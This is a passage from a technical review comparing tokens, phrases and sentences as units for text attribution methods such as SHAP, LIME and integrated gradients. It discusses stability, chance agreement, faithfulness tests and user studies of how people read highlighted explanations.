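| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB | +5 to +22 | −17 to +14 | +62 to +67 |
| Medical | +9 to +17 | −17 to +2 | +25 to +65 |
| Wiki | −25 to −4 | −44 to −6 | +12 to +36 |

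Sentences did better with all four models in the repeated runs, and in ten of twelve cases in the untrained test. In the retraining test they did better on IMDB and Medical but worse on Wiki with every model.

Low overlap after retraining doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong. The two BERT classifiers for IMDB made the same prediction for 98% of reviews, but they may have relied on different words. On Medical, the pairs agreed on only 80% to 91% of predictions, so some of their explanations should differ.

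Sentences did less well with integrated gradients. After retraining, they still had a higher overlap than tokens on IMDB and Medical with most models, though not on Wiki. But in most cases they also had a higher overlap with the untrained model, so the sentence scores depended less than the token scores on what the classifier had learned.

### Where the gain in repeated runs comes from

Sampling error explains most of the gain in stability across repeated runs. Zafar and colleagues gave SHAP 2,048 samples plus two for each unit. A ten-sentence review therefore gets 2,068 samples, more than the 1,024 possible combinations of its sentences. A review of 232 tokens gets 2,512 samples for about $7\times10^{69}$ combinations. The smaller gain on Wiki fits this explanation, because 117 sentences also have far more combinations than SHAP can sample.

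The gain mostly disappears if SHAP scores the tokens first and the user then sums them into sentence scores. For BERT on IMDB, the difference in repeated runs falls from +62 to −5 points, and only three of the twelve cases remain positive. A sum includes the sampling errors of all its tokens, so combining tokens into a larger unit doesn't by itself make the score reliable. Treating the sentence as one unit from the start avoids those errors. More samples would also make the token scores more stable, but would require more model runs.

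Summing kept much of the gain after retraining. For BERT, the difference was +17 points instead of +20 on IMDB and +14 instead of +15 on Medical. On Wiki, it changed from −25 to +5.

### How much overlap is chance?

Two explanations can select some of the same units by chance, and this overlap is larger when there are fewer units to choose from. If each explanation's top three units were random, two explanations would share an average of 0.9 sentences out of ten, but only 0.045 tokens out of 200.

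Zafar and colleagues selected the same share of units, which removes most of this difference in the average overlap but not in its spread. Suppose a text has eight sentences and two explanations each select two of them at random. The selections are identical in 1 of 28 cases (4%) and share no sentence in 15 of 28 (54%), so the median overlap is zero. If each explanation instead selects 50 of 200 tokens at random, the overlap is almost always close to 0.14.

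Random scores would thus give an overlap about 14 points lower for sentences than for tokens on a text of this size. The untrained test counts a lower overlap as better, so this difference alone could produce much of the advantage for sentences on IMDB and Medical. For BERT on IMDB, the selected sentences had no overlap in 49% of reviews, compared with 8% for tokens. Random selections from eight sentences would have no overlap in 54% of cases, so chance could account for the 49%.

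The retraining result is harder to attribute to chance. The two BERT classifiers had identical top sentences in 53% of IMDB reviews, far more than random scores would give. (They never had identical top tokens, but that would require dozens of tokens to match.)

### Removing sentences leaves more natural text

Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020), in *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, give another reason to prefer sentences as units for methods such as LIME and SHAP. Removing random words breaks the grammar, so a classifier's prediction may change because the text is ungrammatical rather than because information is missing. They imagine a sentiment classifier that is perfect on natural text but gives the opposite answer when a text has no verb. Removing "was" from "The food was nice" would change its prediction, but that change doesn't show how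 it classifies normal reviews.

To measure the damage, they removed one random sentence from each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and separately removed the same number of random words. They compared BERT's vectors for the original and altered texts using the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that points must move to turn one set into another. The distance was 4.1 after removing sentences and 8.6 after removing words. Since the word counts matched, the difference comes from which words were removed.

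In a second test, a classifier had to distinguish the vectors of altered texts from those of original texts. It did little better than guessing when one sentence was missing, except with RoBERTa, but it could often detect when just five scattered words were missing. The result held for Wikipedia, news articles, Amazon reviews and Reddit comments.

Rychener and colleagues then built a sentence-based explainer, GUTEK. It removes as few sentences as possible at a time and fits a linear model to the outputs. They tested it on a task where a classifier predicts whether a passage answers a question, so the sentence containing the answer should get the highest score. On a scale where 100 means the explainer always finds this sentence, GUTEK reached 88.6 with ten altered texts per passage. LIME, with its word scores summed for each sentence, reached 37.7 with ten altered texts and 58.0 with a hundred.

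Ten altered texts are nearly enough to score the five sentences of an average passage, but far too few to score its 138 words. LIME still did worse than GUTEK with 1,000 altered texts, so the number of samples doesn't fully explain the gap. GUTEK also removes less text at a time than LIME, which may account for some of its lead. The correct answer in this test is always a sentence, so the test can't show whether word scores would have been better at finding the relevant part of that sentence.

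Rychener and colleagues don't recommend sentences for every text. They suggest that words may work better for tweets and paragraphs for very long texts.

### Do different methods agree more about phrases?

Attribution methods often select different tokens as the most important. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, asked whether the methods still select the same phrases. They compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP's Partition explainer and integrated gradients, on a DistilBERT model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. A parser divided the texts into short, non-overlapping phrases, with an average of 24.4 tokens and 15.3 phrases per text. A phrase counted as selected if a method selected any of its tokens.

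Some disagreements between attribution methods occur within a single phrase or word. When the plain gradient selected the noun in a phrase such as "the ships", gradient times input selected "the" about half the time. In another example, methods highlighted different pieces of "unloading", which the tokenizer had split into "un" and "##loading".

The agreement score for two methods is 0.5 if they select no tokens in common and 1 if they select the same tokens. If two methods select four tokens each and share two, the two shared tokens count 1 each and the four selected by only one method count ½ each, which averages to 0.67. The number of selected tokens varied by text because the rule kept every token whose score was above average and higher than its neighbours' scores.

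| | Tokens | Phrases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average agreement between methods | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Chance, with four tokens selected per text | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Chance, with the methods' own selection rule | 0.56 to 0.60 | 0.64 to 0.69 |

Kamp and colleagues corrected for chance agreement, but used the wrong baseline in the comparison behind their main conclusion. They subtracted the chance level for four tokens per text, which leaves agreement 0.07 above chance for tokens and 0.12 for phrases. But the methods' own selection rule picked up to 7.3 tokens per text on average, which makes chance agreement more likely. The last row comes from a later check in the same paper, which compares each method's scores with a shuffled copy of themselves. This gives average chance levels of about 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for phrases, so the methods agree only about 0.03 more than chance for both. Nearly all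 the improvement from tokens to phrases could therefore be due to chance.

They also tried a stricter selection rule that ignores negative scores. With this rule, agreement between LIME and the Partition explainer, the two methods that agreed most, was 0.81 on tokens and 0.83 on phrases, with chance levels of 0.55 and 0.60. Compared with chance, their agreement was slightly better on tokens.

Agreement on a phrase can also hide an error. If one method selects "the" and another selects "ships", both have selected the same phrase, but the first may simply favour short function words. *Explanation Bias is a Product*, a follow-up by Kamp and two other researchers, tested for such preferences with artificial texts and random labels, so no token carried information about the class. Even so, on ModernBERT, a newer version of BERT, the plain gradient favoured the start of the text and integrated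 gradients favoured full stops over commas.

### A fair comparison of unit sizes

A common way to test an explanation is to remove the highest-scoring units until the prediction changes. For BERT on IMDB, Zafar and colleagues had to remove 15% of the text when the units were tokens and 61% when they were sentences. On Wiki, the figures were 38% for tokens and 57% for sentences.

These numbers favour tokens because a token explanation can remove one word without removing the rest of its sentence. If only one word in a twenty-word sentence affects the prediction, a sentence explanation has to remove the other nineteen as well. Counting removed units instead of the amount of text removed would favour sentences, because one sentence usually contains more evidence than one word. Broken grammar also complicates the comparison, since it can change the prediction even if the removed words were unimportant.

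Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) present *CafGa*, a tool that lets users choose their own units. They avoid the counting problem by plotting the change in the model's output against the percentage of words removed, not the percentage of units.

A similar problem affects tests that use scores as probabilities. In these tests, a token with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying in the text. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that a method with higher average scores keeps more of the text, so it can look better just for that reason. Their solution is to raise all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ tokens:

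$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

For example, scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 keep half of the tokens on average. Squaring them gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which keep 36% on average. Huang and Chan used this to compare methods, not unit sizes, on Llama and Mistral models. For units of different lengths, the average would need to weight each score by the number of words in its unit.

These ideas suggest the following test for comparing words with sentences:

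1. Choose how much text to remove, such as 10% and 20% of the words, and use the same amounts for both.
2. Rank the units by score per word, so that long sentences don't come first just because they are long. Remove units from the top of the list until they reach the chosen amount, skipping any that would exceed it.
3. As a control, remove random units of the same kind with the same total number of words. Subtract the effect of this removal from the effect of removing the top units.
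4. Allow the same number of model runs for both explanations.

Suppose that removing the top 20% of words lowers a prediction's probability by 0.60, and removing random words lowers it by 0.30. For sentences, the drops are 0.45 and 0.10. Removing the top words has the larger total effect, but the difference from the random control is larger for sentences (0.35) than for words (0.30). Without the control, the drop caused by damaged grammar would have counted in favour of the word explanation.

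For a fair test of stability, word-level and sentence-level explanations should select the same share of the text's words, with every word in a selected sentence counting as selected. Shuffling the scores among the units and measuring the overlap again gives the chance level, which must be measured separately for words and sentences because it differs between them.

### Results on generative models

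Newer studies of generative models mostly test whether an explanation is accurate or useful, not whether it stays the same after retraining. They don't find one best unit.

*Tokengeist* compares sentences with words as units on 122 target passages from agent conversations, using Llama 3.1 8B. Sentences worked better for attention weights, which tend to be high on punctuation and other uninformative tokens. A single function word with a high weight can top a ranking of words, but averaging over a sentence reduces its effect. AttnTrace, which uses only the highest-scoring tokens in each unit, worked better with words. On TauBench, switching from sentences to words raised the share of original sources it found by 28 percentage points but made the method too slow for regular use.

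The choice of benchmark can decide the result too. In *TokenShapley*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that sentence scores are too coarse for tracing a number, year or name in an answer. Their token-based method was 11% to 23% more accurate than earlier methods on four benchmarks. But these benchmarks measure token-level attribution, just as the test of GUTEK required a sentence as the answer. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) instead replaces tokens, which it calls noisy, with sentences for models that users can reach only through an API.

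Explanations that a model writes itself can also change with the unit. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) asked models to decide whether two database records describe the same thing, and to score the evidence either by single token or by whole attribute, such as a name or an address. The correlation between the two sets of scores was often close to zero. These scores are a model's own statements about its decision, so the mismatch is weak evidence about methods that calculate scores from the model's outputs. Still, users can't assume that a model's token scores add up to its scores for larger units.

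Boyle and colleagues give an example where phrases worked better than sentences. For a customer who doesn't eat raw meat, GPT-4o mini advised against a restaurant whose only dish is steak tartare. Sentence scores identified the two relevant sentences. When the user split them into phrases such as "signature and only dish", the explanation's score on the removal test, which measured the amount of text in words, rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

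In the CafGa study, ten people also made explanations with their own choice of units. Four machine-learning experts compared these with automatic explanations and chose the human-made one as most helpful 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and the Partition explainer's 8%. The sample is very small, and the explanations differed in their scoring methods as well as their units. People who choose their own units may also find an explanation convincing because it matches what they expected, which is one reason CafGa shows the result of the removal test.

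### Do highlighted sentences help readers?

Zafar and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge whether IMDB reviews were positive and whether Wiki articles were promotional. The workers saw plain text, text with highlighted words or text with highlighted sentences. When a word was split into pieces, the researchers averaged the pieces' scores. Highlighting covered at most 10% of the text in both highlighted versions, even if it had to stop mid-sentence. In an average IMDB review, 10% is 23 words, or about one sentence.

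| Dataset | No highlights | Words | Sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB, accuracy | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Wiki, accuracy | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

On IMDB, people did best without any highlights. The three conditions differed significantly overall, but the difference between words and sentences was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (p = 0.03, threshold 0.017). On Wiki, none of the differences in accuracy was significant. Workers on Wiki were faster with sentences than with words, averaging 2,047 seconds versus 3,134, but their times varied widely.

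The accuracy results are even less certain than these tests suggest. Each worker judged 50 texts, so each condition had only 12 to 15 workers. The tests treat all judgments as independent, although a careful worker tends to do better on all 50 texts. The task also measured how well workers classified the texts, not how well they understood the classifier.

Sentences have the clear advantage of giving readers context. In an example from Rychener and colleagues, LIME highlighted "worst" in a negative film review, while the sentence explanation showed that the reviewer was complaining about the villain, not the screenplay. But a single word is quicker to read, so the better choice depends on whether the reader needs that detail.

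### How people read word scores

Readers can misunderstand even a correct score if they misjudge the colours that represent it. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowd workers 150 short review sentences in which each word had a random colour intensity. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, from 1 to 7. Randomising the colours let the researchers separate the effect of colour from the effect of the words.

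Colour intensity had by far the strongest effect on ratings, as it should, but ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. The rise may come from the larger coloured area behind longer words. People also gave higher ratings to words with a strong positive or negative meaning, so they partly rated what they themselves considered important.

Word length also affected ratings in a German study with a fact-checking task and in a third study with real integrated-gradients scores. In the third study, bar charts removed the effect, because every word's bar had the same width. If coloured area causes the bias, a highlighted sentence could look more important than a highlighted word with the same score, though Schuff and colleagues didn't test sentences. A chart with one bar of equal width per unit would be a simple precaution.

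In some scripts, attribution charts need checking for readable labels. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (Zia and Malik, 2026) found that default SHAP and LIME plots garbled Urdu, Arabic, Hebrew and Persian words. The scores were correct, but readers couldn't tell which words they belonged to. A text-recognition program that read the labels had character error rates between 0.82 and 0.98.

People also combine words into phrases when an explanation gives only word scores. One worker in the study by Schuff and colleagues had to rate "it" in "took care of it". The worker commented that the word means nothing outside the phrase, but gave it the highest rating because the spaces between the words had no colour, which suggested that the model had judged "it" separately.

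In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) showed 100 crowd workers coloured sentences from Wikipedia to test whether a word's colour changes how important its neighbours seem, such as whether the colour of "New" affects "York". With random colours, a strongly coloured word made the word after it seem more important if the two formed a common phrase. If they didn't, a strongly coloured neighbour on either side made a word seem less important by contrast.

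Neighbouring words also affected ratings when the colours showed real SHAP values, but the pattern changed. Within phrases, the effect came from the word on the right, and it could raise or lower the rating. The direction of the bias is therefore hard to predict, and it may differ for other languages or for expert readers. A single score for "New York" would at least remove the need to divide importance between the two words. But Jacovi and colleagues showed people only word scores, so their study doesn't show whether readers would interpret a phrase score more accurately.
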